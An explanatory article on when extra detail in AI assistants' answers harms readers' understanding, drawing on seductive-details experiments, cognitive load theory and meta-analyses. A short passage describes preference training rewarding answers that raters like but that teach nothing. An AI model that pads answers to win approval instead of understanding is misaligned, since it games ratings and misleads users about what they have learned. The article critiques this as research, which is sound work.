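# When extra detail in AI assistants' answers harms understanding

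## What counts as extra detail, and what counts as understanding

AI assistants often add background, asides, caveats or a closing restatement that the user did not ask for. Some of this is extraneous detail, meaning material that does not help the particular reader reach their goal, even if it is true or interesting. Educational psychologists have studied extraneous detail in textbooks and lessons since the 1980s, and have often found that learners remember less of the main point when it is included. But other additions help. A good example can let the reader follow an explanation they would otherwise not have understood, so an answer's length is a poor guide to whether it contains too much.

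Take the question "Why does salt melt ice?" A short correct answer, which follows the account in Just Ask Antoine!'s *Why does salt melt ice?*, a page for chemistry students, could run like this:

> Molecules constantly break away from the ice into the thin film of water on its surface, while others freeze back on. Dissolved salt replaces some of the water molecules in the film, so fewer freeze back on, but just as many break away. The ice therefore melts, and the salty water freezes only below 0 °C.

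Suppose an assistant adds four more sentences:

- "The word 'salary' goes back to the Latin word for salt."
- "In other words, salt water needs a lower temperature than pure water to turn into ice."
- "Calcium chloride, another chemical that melts ice on roads, gives off heat as it dissolves."
- "Say that 100 molecules leave the ice every second and 100 freeze back on; if salt takes the place of ten in every hundred molecules in the water, only about 90 freeze back on, and the ice shrinks by about ten molecules a second."

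These sentences are all correct, but they add different kinds of detail. The line about salaries is a *seductive detail*, which is interesting and related to the topic but irrelevant to what the reader is trying to understand. *Seductive details hamper learning even when they do not disrupt* (Kienitz, Krebs and Eitel, 2023) traces the idea to work from 1989. The sentence that begins "In other words" is *redundant detail*, because it repeats what the answer has already conveyed. The molecule count is a *useful elaboration*, which helps the reader grasp the main point. It shows why ice should shrink even though salt doesn't speed up melting.

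The fact about calcium chloride is relevant to melting ice, and the user may want it some day, but the question "why?" can be answered completely without it. It is relevant but unneeded detail. It also carries a risk that the salary line does not, since a reader may conclude that heat from the dissolving salt is what melts the ice. John Margrave, a chemistry professor, made that mistake in the Scientific American article *Why do we put salt on icy sidewalks in the winter?*, and Arthur Pelton, a chemical engineer, corrected him there. Dissolving ordinary salt absorbs heat overall, and you can feel a glass of water cool as you stir some in.

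Human experts also write answers that are mostly extra detail. On the University of Illinois' *Lowering of Melting Point* (2007), a page where physicists reply to questions from the public, a 14-year-old asked why salt stops water from freezing. The original reply covered road crews, home-made ice cream, the freezing temperatures of 10 and 20 per cent salt solutions, and how "hungry" salt is for water. On rereading it, one of the physicists admitted that they had "said many interesting things but did not actually answer the question", and added a new explanation above it.

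### The same sentence for a different reader

Much of the detail that didn't help Rachel would help a road engineer who asks the same question because she has to decide what to put on a bridge tonight. She already knows why salt lowers the freezing point. She needs to know from the old Illinois reply that salt melts only a little of the ice below about 15 °F (−9 °C) and none below about 0 °F (−18 °C), when sand is the better choice. She may also want to know that many cities spray salt solution before ice forms, because salt works only once it is dissolved in liquid water, as Scientific American's *Salt Doesn’t Melt Ice* explains.

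The labels are different for her. Calcium chloride is one of her options, so the sentence about it is useful (though the University of Illinois physicists add that the extra heat is not enough of an advantage for most places to switch from cheap ordinary salt). The molecule count, which helped the child most, is redundant for her. If the child didn't follow the first version, the restatement that begins "In other words" may be the first sentence the child understands, in which case it isn't redundant. The salary line is extraneous for both of them, although it would be the most useful part for a pupil writing about the history of words.

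A reader's goal may also not match her knowledge. When the same engineer helps her son with his homework that evening, she has an expert's knowledge but a child's goal, so the molecule count becomes useful again.

This is a problem for any assistant that does not know who is asking. *Clarify User Expertise* (2026), a paper on fitting chatbot answers to the user's proficiency, specifies short answers for novices that avoid jargon and explain the basic concepts, and dense answers for experts that begin with the conclusion and leave out the basics. These specifications come from a general model of how people acquire skill, so they are more a reasonable design target than a finding about what people learned. Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026) take a compatible view in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, arguing from real chatbot conversations that how comprehensible an answer is depends on the user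 and the task as well as the text.

### Working memory and cognitive load

The usual explanation for why a true and harmless sentence can hinder a reader starts with working memory, the small store in which people hold whatever they are thinking about. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put its capacity at about seven items. Nelson Cowan later put it at about four chunks, where a chunk is a group of items that a person treats as one unit. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* gives the example of 911 007 101 123, which is twelve digits but only four chunks for someone who finds each group meaningful. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes experiments in which people held about three chunks when they could not silently rehearse the list.

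Cognitive load theory applies these limits to teaching. Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas (2019), in *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design*, stress that the limits apply only to new information. People can recall whatever they have already organised in long-term memory as a single piece, however complicated it is. A chemist can therefore think "freezing point depression" with most of her working memory still free, while a child has to build the same idea out of parts.

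Chen, Paas and Sweller (2023), in *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity*, measure complexity by counting the connected elements that a learner must hold in mind at the same time. Somebody can learn that Na stands for sodium without thinking about Cl and chlorine, so a long list of chemical symbols is hard to learn but not complex. Solving 3x = 9 is complex for a beginner, because the three lines of working contain 15 symbols that make sense only in relation to one another. The salt explanation is complex in the same way, because the reader has to keep in mind together that molecules leave, that molecules return, and that salt slows only the return.

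The effort that this takes is the *intrinsic cognitive load* of the explanation, and it depends on the material and on what the reader already knows. *Extraneous cognitive load* is mental effort spent on how material is presented and not on understanding it. Both draw on the same small store. A child who is halfway through comparing the two flows, and then meets a line about Latin and salaries, has to work out whether wages have anything to do with ice. (The theory used to include a third, "germane" load. Sweller and colleagues now treat it as the working memory that goes into handling the intrinsic load, and *Can students benefit from prompting during experimentation?* also keeps only two kinds.)

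Two predictions follow. First, extra material should do the most harm when the main explanation is already demanding. A user who asks for the boiling point of water can probably ignore an aside. Second, help meant for beginners should burden people who know the subject, because they must read through it and compare it with what they already know. Kalyuga's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* describes this second pattern, in which a technique that reduces the mental load on novices stops helping more knowledgeable learners or even sets them back.

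The theory has weaker support on repetition. It holds that saying the same thing twice takes extra effort to follow, because the learner has to process both versions to discover that they match. In a 1991 experiment by Chandler and Sweller, learners did better with only a diagram of blood flow through the heart and lungs than with the diagram plus text that described the same flow. But *Two types of redundancy in multimedia learning* (Trypke, Stebner and Wirth, 2023), a review of 63 studies, found that duplicated content often helped, depending on what the learners already knew. These studies mostly combined pictures, speech and text, so they are only loosely relevant to a chatbot that repeats itself in prose, but they are still a good reason not to assume that every restatement does harm.

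The evidence for the mechanism is also incomplete. Sweller and colleagues acknowledge that many early experiments never measured load. If a change in teaching improved test scores as predicted, researchers counted that as support for the theory. Kienitz and colleagues did ask learners about load, but the extraneous load learners reported did not account for the harm seductive details did to their recall. Cognitive load theory seems more useful for guessing when extra detail will hurt than for explaining exactly how.

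### Retention, comprehension and transfer

"Understanding" covers several abilities, and an addition can affect one and leave another alone.

*Retention* is how much of the main content a person can recall afterwards. Kienitz and colleagues measured it in an experiment that used a lesson on how lightning forms. People had six minutes to write down everything they had learned. A rater who did not know which version each person had read then gave one point for each of nine main ideas, or half a point if the idea was only partly there.

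*Comprehension* means understanding how the parts of an explanation fit together. A reader may remember "salt lowers the freezing point" word for word and still believe that salt works by pulling molecules off the ice. Asking whether salt changes how fast molecules leave the ice or how fast they join it would expose the error, but asking the reader to repeat the answer would not.

*Transfer* is how well a person can use what the answer explained to solve a new problem. "Would sugar melt ice?" is a fair test because the short answer never mentions sugar, but a reader who followed it can work out that dissolved sugar must also take the place of water molecules, and so melt ice. A harder question is whether a substance with larger molecules would work better. It would not, but Just Ask Antoine! warns students that its own diagram tempts them to think it would, because the foreign molecules look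 like obstacles. So even an elaboration that makes the mechanism vivid can mislead people about a new case.

Researchers draw the line between comprehension and transfer in different places. Kienitz and colleagues scored transfer with multiple-choice items that each required an inference from the lesson, which other experimenters might well call a comprehension test. It therefore helps to check what participants had to do, whatever the score is called.

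### Effect size

Tests differ in length and difficulty, so a one-point difference on one test cannot be compared directly with a one-point difference on another. An effect size puts these differences on a common scale by expressing the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. The usual symbol for effect size is d, but some papers report g, which is d with a slight correction for small samples.

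The lightning lesson supplies an example. People who read it without seductive details recalled 2.56 of the nine ideas on average, and people who read it with them, and with no warning that they were irrelevant, recalled 1.77. The standard deviations in the two groups were 1.65 and 1.27, which pool to about 1.48. So:

d = (2.56 − 1.77) / 1.48 ≈ 0.53

By a common rule of thumb, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.53 means that the average reader of the plain version recalled more than did about 70 per cent of those who read the other version. The gap in recall was less than one idea out of nine. On the transfer test, the averages were 27.30 and 26.38 out of 41, a d of about 0.3, and Kienitz and colleagues could not rule out chance. The same additions clearly hurt retention, but it is unclear whether they hurt transfer.

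Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* reports a 2025 meta-analysis in which Tetzlaff and three co-authors pooled the results of 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. Among learners who knew little about the subject, those given more instructional support did better than those given less, with an effect size of 0.505. Among learners who knew a lot, the effect size was −0.428, so extra support hurt them nearly as much as it helped the beginners. "Support" here covers far more than added sentences, but the reversal is what one would expect if the child gains from the molecule count and the engineer loses by it.

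### Why ratings are a separate matter

Satisfaction is how much a person likes an answer. Confidence is how sure the person feels that they understood it, or that it is right. Neither measures understanding, although both are much easier to collect. A user can click a thumbs-up in a second, while a transfer test needs one person to write the questions and another to answer them.

Explanations can get high ratings without helping people learn, even when the rater is a machine. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) compared explanations written by large language models with brief ones written by experts. Other language models rated the machine-written explanations highly, but people who studied these longer explanations did no better than people who taught themselves. The short expert explanations helped learners who had started out stronger, though this finding needs to be replicated because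 the comparison between stronger and weaker learners was exploratory.

The distinction matters for AI assistants because developers use ratings to train them. In *preference optimization*, people, or models that imitate them, compare answers to the same question, and training makes the assistant more likely to give the kind of answer they choose. If raters enjoy the line about salaries and pick the answer that contains it, the assistant will produce more lines like it, whether or not anyone learned more about ice.

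## The lightning lesson: six added sentences and what they cost

Psychologists studying seductive details have repeatedly used one short science lesson, which explains the chain of causes that produces lightning. Warm, moist air rises and forms a cloud. Rising water and falling ice collide inside it and build up electric charge, which runs down to the ground and back up as a flash. Harp and Mayer (1998), in *How Seductive Details Do Their Damage*, gave students this lesson with or without short illustrated anecdotes about what lightning does to people and things. In four experiments, students who got the anecdotes recalled fewer of the main ideas and came up with fewer solutions to new problems.

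Harp and Mayer considered three explanations:

- *Distraction*: the details draw the reader's attention away from the important sentences.
- *Disruption*: the details come between the steps of the explanation, so the reader fails to connect a cause with its effect.
- *Diversion*: the details bring the wrong background knowledge to mind, and the reader organises the whole passage around it.

*Effects of Seductive and Boring Details on Readers' Comprehension of Explanatory Texts* (Johnston, 2002) describes the idea that a diverted reader might mistake a lesson about the causes of lightning for one about its effects.

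Harp and Mayer tested remedies suggested by each explanation. Distracted readers should do better if the text points to what matters, so Experiment 1 highlighted the main ideas and Experiment 2 stated the learning objectives. Readers who have lost track of how the ideas connect should do better if the text's structure is obvious, so Experiment 3 added signalling, or cues such as numbered steps. None of these changes reduced the harm.

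In Experiment 4, Harp and Mayer grouped the details at the beginning or the end of the passage. If details do harm by separating causes from effects, either placement should leave the causal chain intact. If they do harm by diverting the reader, the beginning should be the worst place for them, because the reader is still working out what the passage is about. Details at the beginning increased the harm and details at the end reduced it, so Harp and Mayer concluded that diversion was the cause.

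The first three experiments are weaker evidence against the other two explanations than they may seem. Highlighting could fail because readers were never distracted, or because it is too weak to draw their attention away from a story about a lightning strike. Johnston also points out that all three processes could happen at once. Suppose a reader holds a sentence about golfers in working memory, expecting the text to explain how it fits. To make room, she forgets the previous step about the cloud. She then can't connect the next step to it, and the golfers also remind her of other things she knows about lightning strikes.

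### Six sentences in a spoken lesson

Mayer, Heiser and Lonn (2001), in *Cognitive Constraints on Multimedia Learning*, turned the lesson into a 140-second animation with a spoken commentary. For some students they added six sentences to the commentary. In outline, with the additions in italics, it ran like this:

- *Lightning kills about 150 Americans a year and injures 10,000.*
- Cool, moist air passes over warmer ground, warms up and rises. As it rises it cools again, and its water vapour condenses into a cloud.
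- *Swimmers are "sitting ducks" on a warm, cloudy day.*
- The top of the cloud is cold enough for ice crystals. Droplets and crystals grow too big to stay up, and as they fall they drag air down with them.
- *This falling air can make a flight bumpy, but lightning rarely does much damage to a metal aeroplane.*
- The falling air reaches the ground as gusts of cool wind. Inside the cloud, the rising and falling currents make electric charge build up.
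- *Golfers are at risk because their metal clubs conduct charge so well.*
- The charge comes from rising droplets that collide with falling ice. Negative charge sinks to the bottom of the cloud, and some of it starts down towards the ground in steps.
- *Lightning that hits a beach fuses the sand along its path and fries plants and animals.*
- Positive charge reaches up from a tree or building to meet it. Negative charge then rushes down the path they have made, without much light.
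- *In Maryland, a bolt tore a hole in a football player's helmet, burned his jersey and blew his shoes off.*
- Positive charge rushes up the same path, and this produces the flash that people see.

The six sentences add about 110 words to a lesson of about 285. All are about lightning, but none helps explain how it forms. The golf sentence is particularly awkward because its original wording ends with clubs that conduct "electrical charge", and the next sentence of the lesson begins "The charge results from". A listener may briefly think that the next sentence is still about the clubs, and she can't go back and check as a reader could.

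Afterwards the students had six minutes to explain in writing how lightning works. Mayer and colleagues counted how many of eight key ideas each explanation contained. The students then answered four transfer questions, with two and a half minutes for each. One was why there might be clouds in the sky but no lightning. A good answer was that the top of the cloud might not reach above the freezing level. This wasn't in the lesson, but a student who had followed the lesson could work it out.

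Experiment 1 had 78 students, all of whom knew little about the weather. Those who heard the six added sentences recalled an average of 3.76 of the eight ideas, against 5.07 for those who didn't. They gave 3.05 acceptable answers to the transfer questions, against 3.95. The sentences, about swimmers and golfers, reduced recall by about a quarter and acceptable transfer answers by nearly as much. The effect size for transfer was 0.55. Mayer and colleagues report 0.56 for retention, but this looks like a mistake, since their own averages and standard deviations give about 0.9.

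Half of the groups in that experiment also saw text on the screen. Among students who only watched and listened, the six added sentences had a similar effect, lowering recall from 5.41 ideas to 4.05 and transfer from 4.59 solutions to 3.43.

The on-screen text tested the effect of redundant detail. In Experiment 1 it summarised the commentary in the same words and lowered both scores. In Experiment 2, which had 109 students and no anecdotes, a full transcript cut recall from 5.22 ideas to 3.92 and transfer from 4.64 solutions to 2.75. That transfer loss is about twice what the six irrelevant sentences caused. Mayer and colleagues attribute it to students being unable to read the words while watching a fast animation whose pace they could not control. They say the same duplication may do no harm when the pace is slow or there are no pictures to watch. The comparison with irrelevant sentences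 therefore may not hold for a typical chatbot answer, whose reader has only one stream of words to follow and can stop, skip or reread.

### Early details and late details

In their last two experiments, Mayer and colleagues kept the commentary the same and added six narrated video clips of about ten seconds each. One clip showed an ambulance crew with a lightning victim on a stretcher, and another showed scientists firing rockets into clouds. The argument for such clips is that students who enjoy a lesson will pay more attention and work harder to understand it.

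In Experiment 3, the clips came at intervals during the lesson. The 17 students who saw them gave an average of 3.41 transfer solutions, compared with 4.43 for the 21 who didn't. They also recalled slightly fewer ideas, 2.77 compared with 3.22, but that difference could easily be due to chance with so few students. A researcher who tested only recall would have had no good evidence that the clips did harm.

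In Experiment 4, 16 students saw all the clips before the lesson and 16 saw them after it. The students who saw them first gave 2.94 transfer solutions on average, and those who saw them last gave 4.38. Recall again did not differ significantly (3.37 and 3.81). Ordinary forgetting would have lowered the scores of the students who saw the clips last, because they watched a minute of clips between the lesson and the test. The result fits the diversion explanation well. However, every student saw the clips, so the experiment shows that early clips were worse than late ones, but not whether late clips were harmless.

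Bryant (2010), in *An Examination of Potential Mediating Factors on the Seductive Details Effect*, ran a much larger comparison that did include a group without details. She had 388 undergraduates read six paragraphs about Freud's stages of psychosexual development. Some also read a paragraph of interesting facts about Freud's life, either before or after the other six. Students who read it first did worse on a quiz than those who read it last or not at all.

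Other evidence suggests that late details aren't always safe. In *Effects of Seductive Details on Multimedia Learning* (2014), 78 participants from a Chinese middle school studied a lesson about the economy of an American state. Those who got no seductive details recalled more main ideas than those who got them either first or last. *Seductive details*, a research summary from Australian Catholic University, reports that in one meta-analysis the harm was greater when the details came at the end. The meta-analysis compares different lessons given to different people, so the experiments that moved the same details around within a single lesson deserve more weight.

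An anecdote therefore seems more likely to harm understanding at the start of an answer than at the end, although it may do harm there too. In the answer about salt and ice, opening with the fact about calcium chloride would probably be worse than opening with the line about salaries, because the reader could settle on the wrong cause of melting before reading the right one.

### Interest or just length?

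In these experiments, the version with seductive details was also longer. Johnston notes that the anecdotes in the 1998 experiments added 150 words to a 550-word text, so perhaps any 150 extra words would have done as much harm.

He tested this by writing boring details to match the seductive ones. The seductive sentences in his two texts described things like rockets launched into storm clouds and deep-sea divers who breathe helium. The boring ones included the facts that skyscrapers are the tallest objects in cities and that helium balloons float. Adding either kind of detail lengthened his lightning text from 641 words to 911, and his second text, about white dwarf stars, by a similar amount. In his second trial run, students found the seductive sentences in the lightning text only moderately more interesting, rating them about 4.7 on a seven-point scale, compared with about 3.6 for the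 boring ones.

In the main experiment, 122 students each read one version of one text and wrote down what they remembered. Johnston adjusted the scores for how well each student recalled a practice text. Readers of the seductive version then remembered about 7 percentage points less of the core content than readers of the plain version. Readers of the boring version remembered about 3 points less than readers of the plain version. That difference could be chance when compared across students, but it was reliable when compared across the individual ideas in the texts. The 4-point gap between the seductive and boring versions was borderline significant across students (p = 0.051) and clearer across ideas. Length probably explains some of the harm, but how interesting the added sentences are seems to add to it.

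These students read the text one sentence at a time, at their own speed. Readers of the seductive version spent less time on the core sentences than readers of the plain version, while readers of the boring version spent about as long as the plain group. This suggests that the seductive details distracted readers, an explanation the highlighting experiment had seemed to count against.

In a second experiment, students knew they would have to say whether particular sentences had appeared in the text. Reading times no longer differed between versions, but readers of the longer versions still made more mistakes and tended to answer faster. Johnston had suggested beforehand that such readers might judge a sentence by how plausible it sounded, without checking it against what they remembered.

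Many of the extras in a chatbot's answer, such as a routine caveat or a paragraph of general background, are more like the detail about skyscrapers than the one about the football player. These results suggest that such extras harm understanding less per word than an interesting anecdote does, though they may still harm it somewhat.

### Telling readers what to ignore

Kienitz and colleagues tried to separate diversion from disruption by changing what readers believed about the details. About 248 people, nearly all university students, studied the lightning lesson online for six and a half minutes. This version had 537 words of text and four line drawings. Three of the four groups also got five colour photographs, with 229 words about what happens when lightning strikes.

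One of these groups first read a notice that the information with the photographs was irrelevant and would not be in the test. Another read that the formation of lightning and its consequences were different topics to treat separately. A red frame marked the explanation itself for both groups. The last group got the photographs with no notice and no frame.

| Version of the lesson | Ideas recalled (of 9) | How relevant the details seemed (1 to 5) | Share of study time on details | Transfer score (of 41) |
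|---|---|---|---|---|
| No details | 2.56 | – | – | 27.30 |
| Details, with a notice that they are irrelevant | 2.48 | 2.61 | 17% | 26.39 |
| Details, with a notice to keep the topics separate | 2.09 | 3.28 | 33% | 27.20 |
| Details, with no notice | 1.77 | 3.49 | 22% | 26.38 |

The relevance ratings and study times are the participants' own reports.

Telling readers that the details were irrelevant removed almost all the harm to recall. Readers who got this notice still saw the photographs, and reported trying to connect them with the explanation about as much as readers who got no notice. If failed connections were the main problem, recall should have suffered in both groups. The readers who got the notice did think the details mattered less, and said they spent less time on them. This favours diversion, since a reader who knows that a story about a swimmer is irrelevant is unlikely to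 build her understanding around it.

The evidence against disruption is less convincing. Readers who saw the notice to keep the topics separate recalled somewhat more than readers with no notice, but the difference was not statistically significant. Kienitz and colleagues calculated a statistical power of only 0.37 for this comparison, so the experiment had about a 37 per cent chance of detecting a difference of that size. The result also doesn't clearly separate diversion from distraction, because readers who know that something is irrelevant can look elsewhere. Kienitz and colleagues accept this and treat distraction as a precondition for disruption and diversion, since a reader has to notice a detail before it can mislead her.

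However, time alone does not explain the results. Readers who had to keep the topics separate reported spending a third of their time on the details, more than any other group, and still recalled at least as much as readers who were given no notice. How readers used the details may have mattered more than how long they spent on them.

*When and how seductive details harm learning* (Bender, Renkl and Eitel, 2021) provides more direct evidence for this. After 113 students had studied a lesson with or without seductive details, the researchers asked them to describe what they had been thinking. According to Kienitz and colleagues, the students did this while watching a record of their own eye movements. They reported diversion more often than distraction or disruption, and those who reported more diversion performed worse. People aren't always good at explaining why they failed to learn something,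 but these students' accounts are consistent with the effect of the notice.

Transfer did not differ significantly between the groups, although the 1998 and 2001 papers both found losses. The type of test may explain the difference. Students in the 2001 experiments had to come up with their own answers, while students here judged 41 multiple-choice options, and random guessing would get about half of them right. Kienitz and colleagues found that the items were not very consistent with one another, and they suggest using open questions instead. Their result is therefore weak evidence that seductive details don't harm transfer.

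The notice, which identified the unimportant material, helped readers, whereas the highlighting and learning objectives tried in 1998, which identified the important material, did not. This comparison is only suggestive, because these were different experiments 25 years apart and the notice also showed readers what the test would leave out. Still, an assistant that puts its key sentence in bold and leaves its asides in ordinary prose is using something very like the highlighting that failed.

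A person who asks a question also has good reason to assume that everything in the reply is part of the answer. Readers without a notice rated the photographs and their descriptions at 3.49 out of 5 for relevance, even though none of them helped explain how lightning forms. Kienitz and colleagues suggest that a teacher could say "this part is just for fun", though they consider it safer still to leave the details out. An assistant could likewise say something like "This isn't part of the explanation, but you may find it interesting".

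Another option is to make the aside relevant. In a second experiment with 207 students, Bryant gave some of them a chart that linked the facts about Freud's life to his theory. Students who had the biography without the chart did worse on the quiz than students who had neither. Students who had both did not differ significantly from those who had neither, so the chart seems to have limited the harm without making the biography helpful.

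### From a lesson to a chat window

The two experiments with video clips had only 38 and 32 students, and statistically significant differences in samples that small tend to exaggerate the true effect. The loss of recall in the much larger online experiment is more trustworthy, although it also comes from a single lesson.

The participants were also nearly all beginners. Mayer and colleagues excluded students who reported knowing a lot about the weather, as did Kienitz and colleagues. A meteorologist might well be unaffected by the story about golfers, and Mayer and colleagues doubt they would have got the same results with experienced learners. They also caution that their lesson was a short account of cause and effect, and that results might differ for stories or descriptions.

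The online experiment also gave everyone six and a half minutes, whether they had 537 words to study or 766. That is roughly 80 or 120 words a minute, which is slow for ordinary reading but less generous for memorising a process. Kienitz and colleagues acknowledge that having less to read may have helped the group without details. Lack of time can't be the whole explanation, since Johnston's students set their own pace and still remembered less. Bender, Renkl and Eitel (2021), in *Seductive details do their damage also in longer learning sessions*, also found harm in lessons longer than the usual short ones, when learners thought the details were relevant.

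Perhaps the biggest difference from a chat is that none of these readers had asked how lightning forms. They were mostly students who took part for course credit or the chance of a gift card, and they studied what the researchers gave them. Someone who wants to know why salt melts ice may find it easier to skip a line about salaries, because she can check each sentence against her own question. The closest the lightning experiments came to this was in 1998, when readers were given learning objectives, which did not protect them from the effect of the added sentences. But being given a goal is different from being curious, and none of these experiments tested readers who were looking for an answer to their own question.

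## How large the effect is across experiments, and when it disappears

Researchers have tested seductive details in many lessons besides the one about lightning, including ones on plate tectonics, genetics and geometry. Three meta-analyses have combined such experiments. A meta-analysis averages the effect sizes from many studies, usually giving more weight to the larger ones. In all three, seductive details reduced learning on average, but the harm in the newest was about half as large as in the previous one.

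The first meta-analysis, by Rey in 2012, covered 39 studies. *Inconsistent seduction* (Tislar and Steelman, 2021) gives Rey's averages for recall and transfer. *Keep it Coherent* (Sundararajan and Adesope, 2020) combined 58 papers with 7,521 participants, and ACU quotes its overall figure. *Seductive Details, Cognitive Load, and Academic Achievements* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 177 effect sizes from 50 studies with 20,883 students. In the table, a positive effect size means the details did harm.

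| Meta-analysis | What the tests measured | Effect size | Readers with details who score below the average reader without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rey (2012) | Recall | 0.30 | 62 in 100 |
| Rey (2012) | Transfer | 0.48 | 68 in 100 |
| Sundararajan and Adesope | All outcomes | 0.33 | 63 in 100 |
| Cheng and colleagues | All outcomes | 0.16 | 56 in 100 |

The last column assumes that scores follow a bell curve. It would be 50 in 100 if the details made no difference, so the 2026 figure means that they push about six more readers in every hundred below the average score of readers who didn't see them. In a class of 30 that is two pupils, which a teacher would probably not notice. The lightning experiments that found effects of around 0.5 are well above the 2026 average. A 2014 summary by Mayer and Fiorella, which Tislar and Steelman also cite, found an even higher median of 0.86 for transfer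 across 23 studies, which would put 81 readers in 100 below that score.

### Why the estimates differ

The first experiments found large effects. In 1989 Garner, Gillingham and White asked people to report the important information in a passage they had read. Tislar and Steelman report that 93 per cent of those who read it without seductive details gave all the main ideas, compared with 43 per cent of those who read it with them. But the version with seductive details was nearly 40 per cent longer, so its readers also had more to read.

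Later results are more mixed. In 2019 the journal *Applied Cognitive Psychology* devoted a special issue to seductive details. Of its 11 papers, five found harm, two found a benefit, two found neither and two did not test the question directly. One of the papers that found no harm used the lightning lesson. Tislar and Steelman also warn that publication bias may have inflated the earlier averages, with small experiments more likely to be published if they happened to find a large effect.

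The size of the studies may matter for the same reason. If the 2026 total counts each student once, its studies averaged over 400 students, compared with about 130 per paper in 2020. Cheng and colleagues found that the effect varied with sample size, language and the setting of the lesson. They also used a multi-level model, which accounts for the dependence between results from the same study. Without that correction, an experiment that gave the same 40 people four tests could count as four experiments.

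The analyses also differ on which ability the details harm most. Rey found more harm to transfer than to recall. Cheng and colleagues found the most harm to comprehension, then recall, then transfer. In the 2020 analysis, the six results from studies that tested only transfer averaged 0.46 in favour of the details, although this was not statistically significant. Some of these differences may arise because researchers don't agree on which tests measure comprehension and which measure transfer.

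Of Rey's 39 studies, 11 clearly supported the effect, 13 gave mixed results and 15 did not support it. Such counts, which critics often cite, are weaker evidence against the effect than they seem, because an experiment with 40 people in each group has only about a one in four chance of detecting a true effect of 0.30. Many failures would be expected if the effect were real and modest.

The 2026 figure is probably the best available estimate of the average effect. But details did a lot of harm in some lessons and none in others, so the average is a poor guide to their effect in any particular answer.

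### Does extraneous load explain the harm?

Cheng and colleagues also examined how seductive details harm learning. They used meta-analytic structural equation modelling, which combines correlations from many studies between seeing seductive details, cognitive load and test scores, then estimates how much of the link between details and scores is explained by load. The details seemed to lower scores mainly through extraneous load. Neither intrinsic load nor germane load, which many researchers still measure separately, was a significant path.

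Cognitive load theory predicts this. Pooling studies helps because an indirect path is difficult to detect in one experiment. Kienitz and colleagues could have failed to find one by chance.

Experimenters randomly assign who sees the details, but not who experiences load. Learners usually rate their own load after the lesson. Someone who lost the thread for another reason, such as thinking about a past thunderstorm, may look back and say that the lesson was badly presented. Load would then be a symptom of poor understanding, not its cause. The ratings can also fail to measure effort. If a questionnaire asks whether the lesson contained unnecessary information, people who heard about the golfers should say yes, even if that detail took no effort to process.

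The analysis also cannot distinguish between distraction, disruption and diversion as explanations, since all three could make a lesson feel harder to follow. A better test would change readers' mental load directly, for instance by having some of them remember a string of digits while they read, and then check whether the details harmed those readers more than the others.

### Pace, knowledge and amount

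According to ACU, details did more harm in the 2020 analysis when learners could not control the pace. This is reassuring for chatbot users, who can stop and reread. But Learning and the Brain, drawing on the same analysis, suggests that details distract more in very short lessons than in ordinary classes. This may put chatbot users at more risk, since most chatbot answers take less than five minutes to read. Washington State University's *Seductive details inhibit learning* notes that most of the studies used sessions of six to twelve minutes, so there is little evidence about full classes or thirty-second answers.

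The size of the effect also depends on the format of the extra detail. In Rey's analysis, irrelevant pictures reduced recall by 0.95 standard deviations and transfer by 0.83, while irrelevant text reduced recall by 0.27 and transfer by 0.65. Other kinds of detail had small effects of 0.10 and 0.18. In the 2020 analysis, details did more harm on paper than on screen, and more when they sat next to a useful diagram. Rey's figures for text are the closest match for an assistant that answers in plain text, but they come from the older set of results, which probably exaggerates the effect more.

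Extra detail seems to do less harm to people who know the subject. Zambrano, Centeno Martínez and colleagues (2024), in *Los detalles seductores en el aprendizaje en línea de matemáticas*, taught Ecuadorian pupils to calculate the volume of solids over a live video call. One version illustrated cylinders with a "seductive" picture from the news, of a street vendor throwing a gas cylinder at a thief. In the first experiment, with 156 beginners, pupils who saw seductive pictures did worse relative to their mental effort than pupils who saw useful pictures or none. In the second, with 163 pupils, beginners did worse with seductive pictures than with merely decorative ones, such as a beach or a forest, but more advanced pupils did not. Both kinds of picture were irrelevant to the lesson, so the more gripping ones seem to have been worse for beginners.

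Prior knowledge doesn't always change the effect of extra detail, however. In an experiment for Sundararajan's 2018 dissertation, 169 participants studied material with none, a quarter, half or all of a set of seductive details. Those who already knew more learned more, whatever the amount of detail.

The 2020 analysis found a larger effect when details were frequent, but *Testing the seductive details effect* (Wang, Ardasheva and colleagues, 2021) found the opposite for text. Students received a lesson with no seductive text, short seductive passages or long ones, and those given the long passages did best on transfer. A longer anecdote may be easier to recognise as a digression, or it may happen to contain something useful. The result could also be due to chance, since each group had only about 30 students. Adding more pictures in a companion experiment brought no such benefit.

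The effect also seems to depend on the demands of the lesson. Tislar and Steelman cite an experiment by Park and colleagues in which details helped learners whose cognitive load was low, which fits cognitive load theory. Perceptual load, which is how much the eyes and ears have to take in at once, seems to work differently. In *Does high perceptual load assist in reducing the seductive details effect?* (2021), details reduced recall and understanding when perceptual load was low but not when it was high, possibly because people who are busy taking in the main material have no attention left for the extras. Many chatbot answers explain a difficult idea in a few plain sentences, so they could combine high cognitive load with low perceptual load, the conditions under which extra detail would do the most harm.

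### Matching the length of the added text

Many of these experiments contain confounds, which are differences between the groups other than the one under test. Tislar and Steelman list several besides length. The added sentences may be harder to read than the rest, and no study they found reported the reading level of each separately. Some researchers don't say how they decided that a detail was interesting or unimportant. Many don't tell participants what they are supposed to learn.

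Tislar and Steelman tried to avoid these problems in a study that used a lesson on plate tectonics. They had 55 people rate possible additions for interest and importance, then made three versions of the lesson. The plain version had 987 words, another added 464 words of interesting details, and the third added 458 words of dull ones. The two sets of details were equally unimportant and almost equally hard to read. The researchers recruited 132 undergraduates and gave half of them a printed list of learning objectives to keep during the lesson. After excluding students who had studied geology or a related subject, they had six groups of 16 to 22 people.

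The interesting details reliably lowered scores only among students who had the objectives. On a ten-point test of the main content, those students averaged 8.78 with the interesting details, 9.44 with no added details and 9.60 with the dull ones. On the five-point transfer test, their averages were 3.36, 4.11 and 4.08, in the same order. Among students without objectives, those who read the dull details did better on transfer than those who read no added details (4.39 versus 3.70).

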